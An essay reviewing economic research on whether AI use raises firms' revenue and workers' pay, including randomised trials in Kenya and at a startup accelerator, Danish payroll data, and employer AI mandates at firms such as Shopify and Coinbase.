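*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that, in the Census data, firms using AI in more functions and for more tasks perform better commercially on average. The researchers present this as a correlation, and selection could explain it.

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), working with central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI, and larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use it.

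When asked about the previous three years, 89% of the executives reported that AI had no impact on sales per employee, and more than 90% reported none on employment. Even if every firm that noticed an effect on productivity used AI, those firms would be only about 16% of AI users. Intuit reports that 78% of American users in its survey said AI had improved their productivity. But according to a note under that chart, the figure combines the "top three responses" on a five-point scale whose midpoint is "Neutral", so it may include owners for whom AI made no difference.

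Executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, or by 2.25% in the United States, with larger gains at larger firms. If they are right, the average American firm will gain less than 1% a year, which is too little to ruin most competitors that don't use AI. But the effects could be much bigger in some trades, and the executives made their forecasts before the stronger models of 2026.

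It is unclear whether AI helps large firms increase their lead or helps small firms compete, and the published adoption rates can't settle the question. Allen points out that a large firm is more likely to report using AI because it has more people and operations, any of which might use it, so AI may matter less to its business than to a small firm's.

The best sign that AI is already raising productivity comes from comparing industries. Across 29 European countries, Bick and colleagues found that industries with AI adoption ten percentage points higher had productivity growth two to five percentage points higher over periods ending in 2024. They found a similar link in the United States. The European link was small and statistically insignificant for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI spread, which makes it less likely that AI simply caught on in industries that were already growing faster.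 The researchers stress that they have not shown cause and effect.

Industry figures also pool users with non-users, as the Beijing neighbourhood figures did, so they can't show whether the firms without AI fell behind.

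## Two trials with small firms, in Kenya and at a startup accelerator

Two randomised trials of AI in small firms have measured revenue. In Kenya in 2023, an AI adviser made no detectable difference on average. Owners who were already doing well may have gained, while weaker ones did worse. At a startup accelerator in autumn 2025, firms that learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI earned 1.9 times as much as firms that had the same AI tools but not the lessons. Only the Kenyan trial comes close to comparing users with non-users.

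### An adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. According to the online appendix, 27% worked in food, 21% in clothing and 19% in agriculture. Before the trial, their average profit was 19,550 Kenyan shillings a month, a little over $100.

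A lottery gave 322 of the owners free, unlimited use of an assistant on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers gave it standing instructions about Kenyan small businesses, so it would suggest relatives or an informal savings group, rather than venture capital, to an owner who asked how to raise money. It usually gave three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

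The other 318 owners received a placebo, a business guide from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that such guides rarely change anything, and only one owner in the whole trial mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business. Both groups received some help and regular reminders to use it, so a difference in results was less likely to come from the attention alone.

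About 38% of the control group already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 47 of the 322 owners who had the assistant never sent it a message. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering a tailored adviser. The effect of using AI compared with not using it could be larger, whether positive or negative.

### A small average and a wide gap

Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times and combined the businesses' weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. They measured the index in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the businesses differed from one another.

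| Owners | Effect of the assistant, in standard deviations | Margin of error | Rough equivalent in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | No clear effect |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8% worse |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% better |

After the assistant became available, owners with it averaged 25,987 shillings in monthly profit, and those without it averaged 25,699. The trial still can't rule out a useful average gain. If the top of the range in the table's first row applied to monthly profit, the gain would be around 17%.

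The researchers had committed in advance to comparing stronger and weaker businesses, so they did not pick the groups after seeing a striking result. They put the gap between the two effects at 0.27 standard deviations. Their most conservative check gave 0.23, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.42. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, gives the gap in its abstract as over 0.20. The abstract puts the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10% and reports that the stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%.

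The assistant may not have helped the stronger owners at all, because the range for their estimated effect includes zero. The evidence that it hurt weaker businesses is firmer, which counts against the claim that struggling shopkeepers need AI to catch up. But the weaker owners lost ground only relative to similar owners without the assistant. Average profits in the whole sample rose by about a third during the study, so many weaker owners may still have earned more than before.

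### Similar questions, different choices

The researchers found no sign that stronger owners asked better questions. Weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages and stronger ones 15.5, a difference that could be due to chance, and both groups asked about much the same topics. The researchers also trained a program to work out from an owner's messages which group she belonged to. It was right 49.2% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the larger group. The assistant's answers to the two groups were just as hard to tell apart.

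Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, far more than most people could follow. When asked about recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with it. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. One found a backup power source for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

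A discount can easily do harm. Suppose a coffee seller sells 100 cups a day at 50 shillings each, and each cup costs her 30 shillings. Her daily profit is 2,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 45, she has to sell 134 cups a day to make as much as before. If her real problem is that customers don't pay their debts, the discount makes each sale less profitable without solving that problem.

The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory. They did not randomly assign which advice owners followed, so something else about the weaker owners could explain their losses. Perhaps they had less cash to keep a change going until it paid off.

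Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped weaker workers more, in line with Richard Baldwin's comments about its benefits for average workers. But those experiments gave people narrow tasks, such as writing a press release or answering customers' messages, where nearly all the AI's suggestions might be usable. A business owner also has to decide which problem to work on. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need "expertise as a complement to AI access".

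These findings concern an early model. A chatbot of late 2026 is far more capable, and it might ask a struggling owner about her costs before suggesting a discount. It might also produce even more suggestions, all persuasive. The 8% loss is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect a struggling business today. Owners will probably still find it hard to choose among plausible ideas, but only a new trial could show whether better models have closed the gap. Holtz is optimistic. He mentions some evidence that human coaches can help, and estimates that the assistant, once built, costs only a few dollars per participant.

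### An accelerator where everyone had AI

Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan trial, ran the second trial with Hyunjin Kim and Dahyeon Kim of the business school INSEAD. They reported the results in March 2026 in *Mapping AI into Production*. The participants were 515 startups in INSEAD's AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator, which is a short programme that trains young companies and introduces them to investors. The median team had four members, according to Nielsen in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Just over half of the startups had already launched a product and about a third had revenue, according to Buteau in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*.

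Every firm received roughly $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google Cloud and Nvidia, and could attend three hours of technical training a week and compete for investment. The groups differed in what they were taught at a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms studied standard startup methods, such as drawing up a profile of the ideal customer and testing an idea before building it. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI, and could also attend classes with founders of such companies.

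One example was FazeShift, which automates the collection of customers' payments. Normally, a clerk copies information between spreadsheets, accounting software and a bank's website, then emails the customer. FazeShift had AI do all of these steps and left the exceptions to people. Another example was Ryz Labs, whose founder gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once and tested the resulting versions, instead of spending months building one.

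The workshops addressed what the researchers call the mapping problem, the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's work. Most people start by using AI for whatever they happen to be doing, such as writing an email. That may not achieve much. In Nielsen's example, a job has ten steps of equal length, and if AI doubles the speed of one, the whole job still takes 95% as long. A firm gains more if it can remove several steps, or the delays between them.

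Firms in the AI workshops found an average of 8.8 uses for AI, 44% more than the control group's 6.1. They completed 12% more tasks, mostly internal work such as building the product. They were 11 percentage points more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times the revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for labour did not change.

The trial measured the benefit of knowing where to use AI. Every firm had AI, and the control group averaged about six uses of it. Even before the workshops, at least half of the startups reported three or more uses, according to the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025). The trial therefore could not have shown that "AI firms will out-compete non-AI firms", the lesson Jack Clark of Anthropic drew from it in his newsletter, *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). A founder who declined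 AI altogether might have done worse than the control group, or no worse.

The control firms also had a weekly hour of lessons, on general startup methods. The 1.9 is therefore the advantage of lessons about AI over those lessons, which isn't quite the same as their advantage over an hour of ordinary work.

### How much weight can the 1.9 bear?

The founders reported their own revenue each week during the trial, which lasted about ten weeks. The abstract of *Mapping AI into Production* gives no margin of error for the 1.9. It reports that revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms (the 90th percentile and above).

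With revenue this uneven, a few firms can account for a large gain. Suppose each group has ten firms, nine of which earn $1,000 each. The tenth earns $11,000 in the control group and $29,000 in the workshop group. The totals are $20,000 and $38,000, so the workshop group earns 1.9 times as much, even though nine of its ten firms earn no more than their counterparts. The real pattern was less extreme, since Buteau reports some benefit at all levels, but the workshops probably didn't come close to doubling a typical founder's revenue.

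*The Mapping Problem*, a blog post drafted with help from a chatbot, cites a chart in the paper that fits this reading. According to the post, 48.1% of firms in the control group had any revenue, compared with 46.6% in the treatment group. If those are results from the end of the programme, the workshops helped some firms earn more without helping more firms start earning. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in paying customers, unless the two measures cover different periods or count customers differently.

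The registration also affects how to read the result. Researchers who register a trial list in advance the outcomes they care about most, which makes it harder to promote a lucky finding afterwards. Kim and her colleagues listed three primary outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. That doesn't invalidate the revenue result, but a trial with many outcomes is more likely to produce a large difference by luck. The March paper also came too early to report six-month survival, and a startup can do very well for ten weeks and then fail.

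There is also reason for some caution about the investment figure. It measures how much money founders said they would seek, which was about $220,000 less in the AI workshops. They had studied Ranger, a software-testing firm that earned money first and put off raising capital. That example might have led them to ask for less even if AI had not cut their costs.

Still, several results agree, which makes chance or wishful reporting a less likely explanation. Only 1.6% of firms dropped out, and independent reviewers checked the reported uses of AI. The workshops quite plausibly raised revenue, but the size of the increase is much less certain and could easily be smaller in a repeat trial.

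### From the trials to a café

| | Kenya | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 640 small businesses | 515 startups |
| What the lottery decided | Access to an AI adviser | Workshops on where to use AI |
| What the control group got | A business guide | The same AI tools and workshops on standard methods |
| AI in the control group | 38% used ChatGPT weekly | About six uses per firm |
| Average effect on revenue | None detected | 1.9 times as much |
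| Who gained most | Possibly owners already doing well | Firms that finished at the top |

The last row groups firms differently in the two trials. In Kenya, the researchers sorted owners by how they were doing before the trial. At the accelerator, the large differences appeared among the firms that ended up most successful. Firms that had started ahead did not gain much more than the rest, according to Nielsen, so a founder could not have predicted from her starting position whether the workshops would help.

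The Kenyan businesses were more like a café. A coffee vendor with many customers who owed money asked the assistant for help, as did the owner of a small hotel that served tea and food to 10 to 15 people a day. Café owners in Leeds or Ohio would recognise both situations, though they probably pay higher rent and have an accountant to ask. They may also want different things from AI. The Kenyan assistant gave business advice, while American firms in the Census count mostly used generative AI for writing and editing. A newsletter is unlikely to hurt a business as much as a poor pricing decision, or to raise its profits by 15%.

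The accelerator result carries over less well. A software startup that builds its product faster can serve many more customers without expanding its premises. Nielsen argues that reorganising work helps most where a firm has plenty of demand but struggles to meet it, but a café with a queue usually needs more seats or staff. Suppose its owner works 50 hours a week and spends five of them on orders, rotas and accounts. If AI halves that time, she saves two and a half hours, or 5% of her week, which might be very welcome but won't come close to doubling her takings.

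The lesson may be more useful to a one-person online shop. Its owner might spend most of the week on product listings, customers' questions, advertising and bookkeeping, all of which AI can help with, and she has no staff to retrain or persuade. But if she makes the goods by hand, she can still sell only as many as she can make. She would also have to find the right uses for AI without an accelerator, $25,000 of credits or a weekly class.

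Many ordinary firms that use AI seem to be in a similar position to the accelerator's control group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of AI-using firms have it assist with tasks. The trial makes it more plausible that, at least among startups, broad use causes some of the better performance associated with it in the Census data. If so, an owner who uses a chatbot once a week to write an advertisement could fall behind a rival who uses AI more broadly, even though surveys would count both as AI users.

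Neither trial shows what happens once most rivals have the same help. The Kenyan businesses were scattered across the country, so an owner with the assistant mostly competed with people outside the study. If the assistant's advice led every kiosk on a street to cut prices, the discounts would bring in few new customers and all the owners would earn less, including any who had never used a chatbot.

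The accelerator's gains may also have come partly at other people's expense. Clark quotes a founder who needed only a few hours to produce "what previously cost $1,000 from an outsourced dev team". The startup saved $1,000 that some developers did not earn, and the trial didn't measure such losses.

### More new firms in China

AI can also affect an existing shop by making it easier for someone else to open one. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and marked those where someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019, because they expected people there to start using generative AI sooner. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the marked areas with others in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's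 release.

After the release, areas with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter than the comparison areas. Across the country, that comes to roughly 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms. The increase came entirely from small firms, with registered capital under 1 million yuan, while fewer large firms opened. It was strongest in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms. Slightly fewer new firms opened in construction and manufacturing.

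The new businesses also had smaller founding teams and fewer shareholders, and more of their founders were starting a firm for the first time. This fits the idea that a chatbot can stand in for a partner who knows how to write a business plan or a contract. But the researchers inferred AI's role from where and when firms appeared, without observing whether any particular founder used it.

China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Comparing areas within the same city removes any recovery that the whole city shared, but business may have revived faster in districts full of technology offices. However, when the researchers marked areas by patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely disappeared, whereas a general revival of inventive districts would probably have shown up there too. The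 two groups of areas had also followed similar trends before the release. AI is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the increase, though the figure of 51,000 depends on the patents being a good guide to who could use AI.

A 6% increase in new firms would raise the number of competitors an existing shop faces by much less than 6%. In a hypothetical town with 100 shops and ten openings a year, it would mean about one extra opening every 20 months, and some of those new shops would soon close. The effect could be larger where the extra firms cluster, or in online retail, where rivals don't have to be nearby.

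Cai and colleagues call generative AI "a pro-competitive force", which is good for customers and people who want to start a business but may be bad for established owners. New rivals could take some of an owner's customers or push down her prices, whether or not she uses AI. Using AI might help her keep up with them, but the Chinese study counted only new registrations, so it doesn't show whether existing firms lost sales or whether AI helped them.

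## Danish employees: AI use matched to pay records

By the end of 2024, Danish employees who used chatbots at work earned more than non-users in the same occupation, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) estimate that chatbot use had an average effect on pay of about zero, and they rule out average effects larger than 2%. Few studies test for a non-user penalty this directly, because few have data on both AI use and earnings for each person.

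The two economists worked with Denmark's statistics office to extend the survey described earlier. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people from 11 occupations in which chatbots can speed up at least one task: accountants, customer-support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The main results use about 25,000 replies to the second round, from 7,000 workplaces. The statistics office could link each reply to the person's monthly tax records through December 2024, which show pay, hours and occupation.

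Only about 22% of the people invited in 2024 gave complete, usable responses. People with strong feelings about AI might be more likely to reply, so the economists randomly varied the prize respondents could win, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in more people, and the extra respondents gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Few participants were writers. The 2024 round included 1,781 people whom the registers listed as marketers, but 325 journalists. Humlum and Vestergaard report no significant effect in any occupation, but their charts of results by occupation omit journalists.

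### The comparison, written out

The calculation is a difference-in-differences, like the invented one for copywriters. For any month *t*, it is:

effect of AI use = (U*t* − U₀) − (N*t* − N₀)

U is the average pay of users, N is the average pay of non-users, and the zero marks November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The economists take the logarithm of pay, so the changes are roughly percentages.

Suppose that users' monthly pay rose from 42,000 to 45,360 kroner and non-users' from 40,000 to 43,200. Both groups gained 8%, so the estimated effect is zero, even though the gap between them grew by 160 kroner. If non-users' pay had risen only 6%, to 42,400 kroner, the estimated effect would be about two percentage points, which is roughly the largest average advantage for users consistent with the real data.

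The economists counted anyone who had used a chatbot for work at least once as a user. People in the comparison group had never used one for work, and their employers didn't encourage it. The economists compared people in the same occupation and adjusted for age, sex and experience.

The main assumption is that without chatbots, the pay of users and non-users would have changed by the same percentage. The economists tracked pay from January 2021 and found that the two groups' pay moved almost together before ChatGPT, with users' pay rising slightly faster. The 2% limit comes from an estimate that subtracts this earlier trend, which assumes that the trend would have continued. The month-by-month estimates, which leave the trend in, rule out changes above 3%.

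An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), gave a tighter limit of 1%. Some accounts still use that figure, including *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025).

### Zero, give or take 2%

Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than the comparison group, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed in full before ChatGPT, so it can't have caused them. DiNardo and Pischke also found higher pay among workers who used computers or pencils, which similarly didn't show that the tools raised pay.

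After November 2022, neither group of users pulled ahead. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same for hourly wages, hours and employment separately. They also found no measurable gain in pay among the people most likely to have benefited, including daily users, those who had started by late 2023, and those who said AI saved them over an hour on each day they used it. The estimates for single occupations were also close to zero but less precise, so the study could have missed a modest effect among marketers, for example.

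The workers themselves had noticed very little. When asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no.

Employees who declined AI even though their employer encouraged it and many of their colleagues used it are probably the best test of the warning that non-users lose ground. In Denmark, up to the end of 2024, their pay developed much like that of non-users at other workplaces, so ignoring the encouragement did not visibly lower their pay.

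Even if non-users lost no more than 2% of their pay on average, some could have lost a lot. If five in a hundred lost a fifth of their pay, the group's average would fall by only 1%. Nobody could identify those five from the records, because pay also varies for many other reasons, and changes in earnings over the two years typically differed by around 30 percentage points among similar workers.

The survey could also have missed people who lost their jobs, because everyone in the comparison still worked in one of the 11 occupations in late 2024. The comparison would exclude, for example, an office clerk who lost her job in 2023 for refusing to use AI and then left office work.

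The pay records partly fill this gap, because the economists also followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. Staff of employers that encouraged AI worked as many hours afterwards as staff of other employers, and jobs disappeared at about the same rate in both groups. This makes widespread dismissals unlikely. But because the comparison is between workplaces, a few dismissed non-users would barely change the results.

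### Users who changed occupation

AI users were more likely than non-users to have moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's release, the one difference between the groups that showed up in the pay records. By December 2024, the difference averaged about 4% of a full-time job per user, roughly as if four more people in every hundred had switched. It was clearest among IT support staff and, to a lesser extent, office clerks. These jobs don't require a licence, and people in them can often choose their own tools.

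Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024. This difference doesn't by itself show that using AI raised their pay, or that non-users missed out on a similar gain.

However, the 12 points come from comparing users who changed occupation with the general workforce, most of whom did not. People often change occupation because the new job pays better, so switchers would probably get ahead of the average with or without a chatbot. A fairer test would compare them with non-users who also switched. About three of the 12 points reflect the higher typical pay of the occupations the users moved into.

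Changing jobs may also lead people to use ChatGPT, since someone new to IT support has more to look up than a colleague with ten years' experience. Humlum and Vestergaard accept both explanations as possible. They have some evidence that users weren't simply people who tend to change jobs, because users had not been moving into these occupations any faster before ChatGPT.

If chatbots do help people into better jobs, those who decline them may be missing a chance of promotion that average pay doesn't yet show. Four extra switchers in every hundred users, each earning 12% more, would raise users' average pay by about half a percent, well within the 2% limit.

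### What employers' encouragement changed

Employers had much more influence over whether people used AI than over what users earned. In the 2024 survey, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it banned them. The rest had no employer policy or didn't know of one. The table gives estimates for a typical worker.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
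|---|---|---|
| None of the measures below | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use, nothing else | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

The rate of use was 57% where employers supplied a chatbot without encouraging its use, and 69% where they only provided training. It was higher than both where employers encouraged use, even though encouragement costs almost nothing. Users whose employers encouraged AI were also more likely to say that it saved time or improved their work.

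Some of these differences may come from selection. Employers that encourage AI tend to be younger and more productive, and they may also have more work that suits it. But the firm characteristics the economists could observe explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so many similar employers had taken different approaches.

That makes encouragement useful for a second test of pay. Workers have little control over their employer's policy, so comparing them by policy avoids much of the selection bias that comes from comparing them by their own choices. The economists again found no effect on earnings. This test is less sensitive, though, because encouragement raised the share of users by only about 36 percentage points. Any effect of AI use on pay would therefore appear at about a third of its real size.

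### Faster work for the same pay

These results seem hard to reconcile with trials in which AI makes people much faster. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, productivity gains are about 15% to 30% in field experiments and higher in controlled ones. Some of the best evidence comes from customer service, where employers already time every conversation.

The best-known study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed a company's introduction of an early AI assistant. Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, reports that the productivity of the 5,172 support agents studied rose by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved by 30% to 35%, while the best agents hardly sped up and the quality of their work fell slightly.

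*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial at Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba randomly chose which customer service agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher ratings. But their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days, so agents with the assistant were not solving more problems.

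Weaker agents gained most at Taobao too. The fifth of agents who had the best ratings before using AI got lower ratings with it, and more of their customers came back. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and the top agents spent longer away from each customer when they used AI. Ni and colleagues suspect the tool interrupted a routine that had worked well.

Both studies measured how well people worked, whereas the Danish records show what people were paid. Several things can happen in between.

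Most Danish users saved much less time than the trials might suggest. On average they reported saving about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The figure was 6.1% for marketers, 3.0% for customer-support staff and 2.5% for journalists. The agents in the trials did one kind of work all day, with an assistant designed for it, while many of the Danes used a chatbot only occasionally.

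This makes the average result less surprising. Even if employers had passed on the full 3% as higher pay, the rise would barely have exceeded the 2% limit, and the study could not have ruled out a rise below that limit. The result for the heaviest users is more informative. They saved over an hour a day, which is more than an eighth of an eight-hour day, but their pay did not grow measurably faster either.

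The time saved mostly went into other work. Of the Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29% did more of the same task. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% more leisure. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Chatbots also created new work. At workplaces that took no active steps on chatbots, 8% of users had entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers promoted their use. Over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking what AI had produced or making sure that people used it properly. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary from RFBerlin, which published the paper, Humlum warns that headline employment and wage figures "will miss the transformation already underway".

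Korean workers gave a different account of their time. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, close to the Danish figure. But people who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure during working hours.

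The contrast may be partly due to the surveys' different questions. The Danes said what they did with the time they saved, whereas the Koreans estimated their hours and output, and the researchers inferred how they used the time. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and an employee may prefer to say that she moved on to another task than that she had a quiet afternoon. Either use of the time could explain flat pay.

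Imas describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton that used work records rather than self-reports and found broadly similar results. It covered 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms. After firms bought AI coding tools, engineers took 8.7% less time on tasks but did not produce more overall. Output rose at firms that sell software, but not at firms such as retailers or banks, which need software for their own use and may not need more of it.

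Finally, an employer can keep the gain until someone renegotiates the salary. Humlum and Vestergaard add that some workers may accept unchanged pay because AI makes the job easier or more interesting, and that others may overestimate how much it helps them.

### Danish pay-setting and early chatbots

Rigid pay scales probably don't fully explain why using AI didn't raise Danish workers' pay. Collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, and a person on a fixed scale can't easily get a raise for working faster. But for most of the occupations in the study, the agreements leave at least part of the pay to negotiation at the workplace. Among workers under an agreement, practically all software developers and 71% of marketers negotiate their pay entirely with the employer. These two groups reported the largest time savings, and their pay didn't rise in response either. Individual pay changes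 also varied widely, which shows that Danish employers can and do treat people differently.

Timing is a more serious concern, because most of these workers negotiate their pay once a year. By December 2024 they had probably had only two rounds of talks since ChatGPT's release, and many had started using AI only after the first. Employers would need time to notice that some staff had become more productive and decide to pay them more for it. American firms that pay large individual bonuses might do this sooner.

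The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Employers may see little reason to give raises to workers who use a tool that saves 3% of the working week, or to reprimand those who don't. They would have more reason if the tool did half the job, but the Danish records end too early to show how employers would respond.

Use has spread since then. In the United States, the share of workers who use generative AI on the job rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, according to other researchers' figures cited in Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026). In Denmark, Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) found that one in five employees used AI daily and that almost half had AI tools from their employer. Humlum and Vestergaard had found daily use among about 16% of workers in late 2024, even though they surveyed only occupations where chatbots are especially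 useful.

It is unclear whether the penalty for not using AI will grow or shrink as more people use it. Employers may come to treat AI use as a normal part of the job and pay those who refuse it less, but using AI also becomes less of an advantage as it spreads.

Studies from other countries address parts of the same question, but with less detail about pay. Henseke analysed interviews with around 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, when 12% used generative AI for their jobs. He found no clear sign that using it had changed which tasks people did. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Finnish records covering the whole population, which show that earnings and hours in exposed occupations moved in line with those in other occupations. Like the Beijing study, this comparison can detect a loss shared by users and non-users, but not a gap between them.

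### Losses that users and non-users share

Like any comparison of users with non-users, the Danish study can't detect a market-wide loss. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this and give several reasons to think any such loss was small.

The 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings before and after ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a large fall across all of them, but weak evidence about any one of the smaller ones. In the economists' headcounts from October 2022, office clerks and teachers made up over half of the workers in these occupations, and journalists about 2%. If every journalist's pay had dropped by a tenth, the group's 20% share of earnings would have fallen by only around 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart.

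The survey answers help more here. Hardly any non-users thought that AI had affected their earnings, and none of the journalists who declined it did. But people can't easily know what they would have earned without chatbots. A journalist who got a smaller raise because of AI could easily blame the advertising market instead.

Humlum and Vestergaard also use an economic model to argue that AI users can affect non-users' pay only if the users' own work or pay changes first. The records showed little change for users or for workplaces that encouraged AI, so by this argument any effect on non-users should also be small. But the model assumes that AI has an effect only when a worker uses it, which leaves out customers who used to pay for product descriptions and now get them from a chatbot. Those customers could reduce the demand for copywriters even if no copywriter had ever used AI.

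Young workers may already have lost ground as a group. In Denmark, as in the United States, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell after 2022 in several exposed occupations, including marketing, journalism and software development. The fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged AI than elsewhere. Across the 11 occupations, the share of workers in this age group fell by about 0.6 percentage points, of which employers encouraging AI could explain at most 0.14 points.

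So a young marketer would not have improved her chances much by avoiding employers that use AI. The rest of the fall may have nothing to do with AI, since the economy was also changing in other ways. But some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they already used it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility, but their comparison of workplaces could not detect it. Their survey would also miss applicants who never got a first job.

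## Employers who require AI use, and recruiters who reward it

Danish employees who declined chatbots lost no measurable pay up to the end of 2024, even where their employers encouraged AI. Some employers elsewhere have since made AI use a condition of a good review, a promotion or the job itself. Recruiters and colleagues also reward or punish AI use, and they sometimes disagree on which it deserves.

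### Shopify's memo and Coinbase's Saturday meeting

In late March 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in a memo that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation at the company, which makes software for online shops. He published the memo a few days later because someone was already leaking it. The rules, which also covered executives, required all projects to use AI at the prototype stage and made AI use part of performance and peer reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*.

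Lütke also restricted hiring. Before asking for more staff, teams "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI", as Fortune (2025) quotes him. Counting AI use in reviews can penalise Shopify employees who decline it. Under the hiring policy, applicants lose the jobs that Shopify decides AI can do, whether or not they use AI themselves, as part of a market-wide loss.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, bought every engineer a licence for two AI coding tools and told them all to sign up by the end of the week or attend a meeting on Saturday. *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he fired those who had no good reason for not signing up. He had asked for very little, and recalled telling them, "You don't have to use it every day yet" (Fortune, 2025). The deadline of less than a week also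 left no time to find out whether the engineers who signed up were getting more done. Armstrong dismissed the others for disobeying an instruction, so the firings are almost no evidence of how good they were at their jobs.

Signing up did not guarantee that engineers would keep their jobs, either. In May 2026 Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff, and any engineers among them had presumably signed up for the tools. Armstrong said he planned to rebuild the company "as an intelligence, with humans around the edge aligning it" (Fortune, 2026).

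### Log-ins, tokens and second thoughts

Accenture, a consultancy with almost 800,000 staff, tied AI use to promotion. In February 2026 it began recording how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. It told associate directors and senior managers that reaching leadership positions would require "regular adoption" of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Two people called some of the tools "broken slop generators", and one said they would "quit immediately" if the policy applied to them.

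Log-ins are a poor measure of whether a manager benefits from a tool. Someone who opens it every week without doing anything scores higher than someone who uses it once a month for something valuable. But Accenture advises other companies on adopting AI, and it defended the policy by saying that it wants to be their "reinvention partner of choice". A consultant who avoids AI may therefore be awkward for the firm even if her work is excellent.

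Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries, on US federal contracts and in some joint ventures from its policy. It could therefore run a difference-in-differences study, comparing how reluctant managers' work changed in the exempt countries and elsewhere, to see whether the policy improved anything besides log-in figures.

Other employers ask staff how they use AI without specifying how much they should use it. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, reports that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG began grading staff on its AI goals in its 2026 reviews. Ring, Amazon's home-security business, requires all applicants for promotion to explain how they use AI. Managers there must also show that AI helps them do "more with less" without adding staff.

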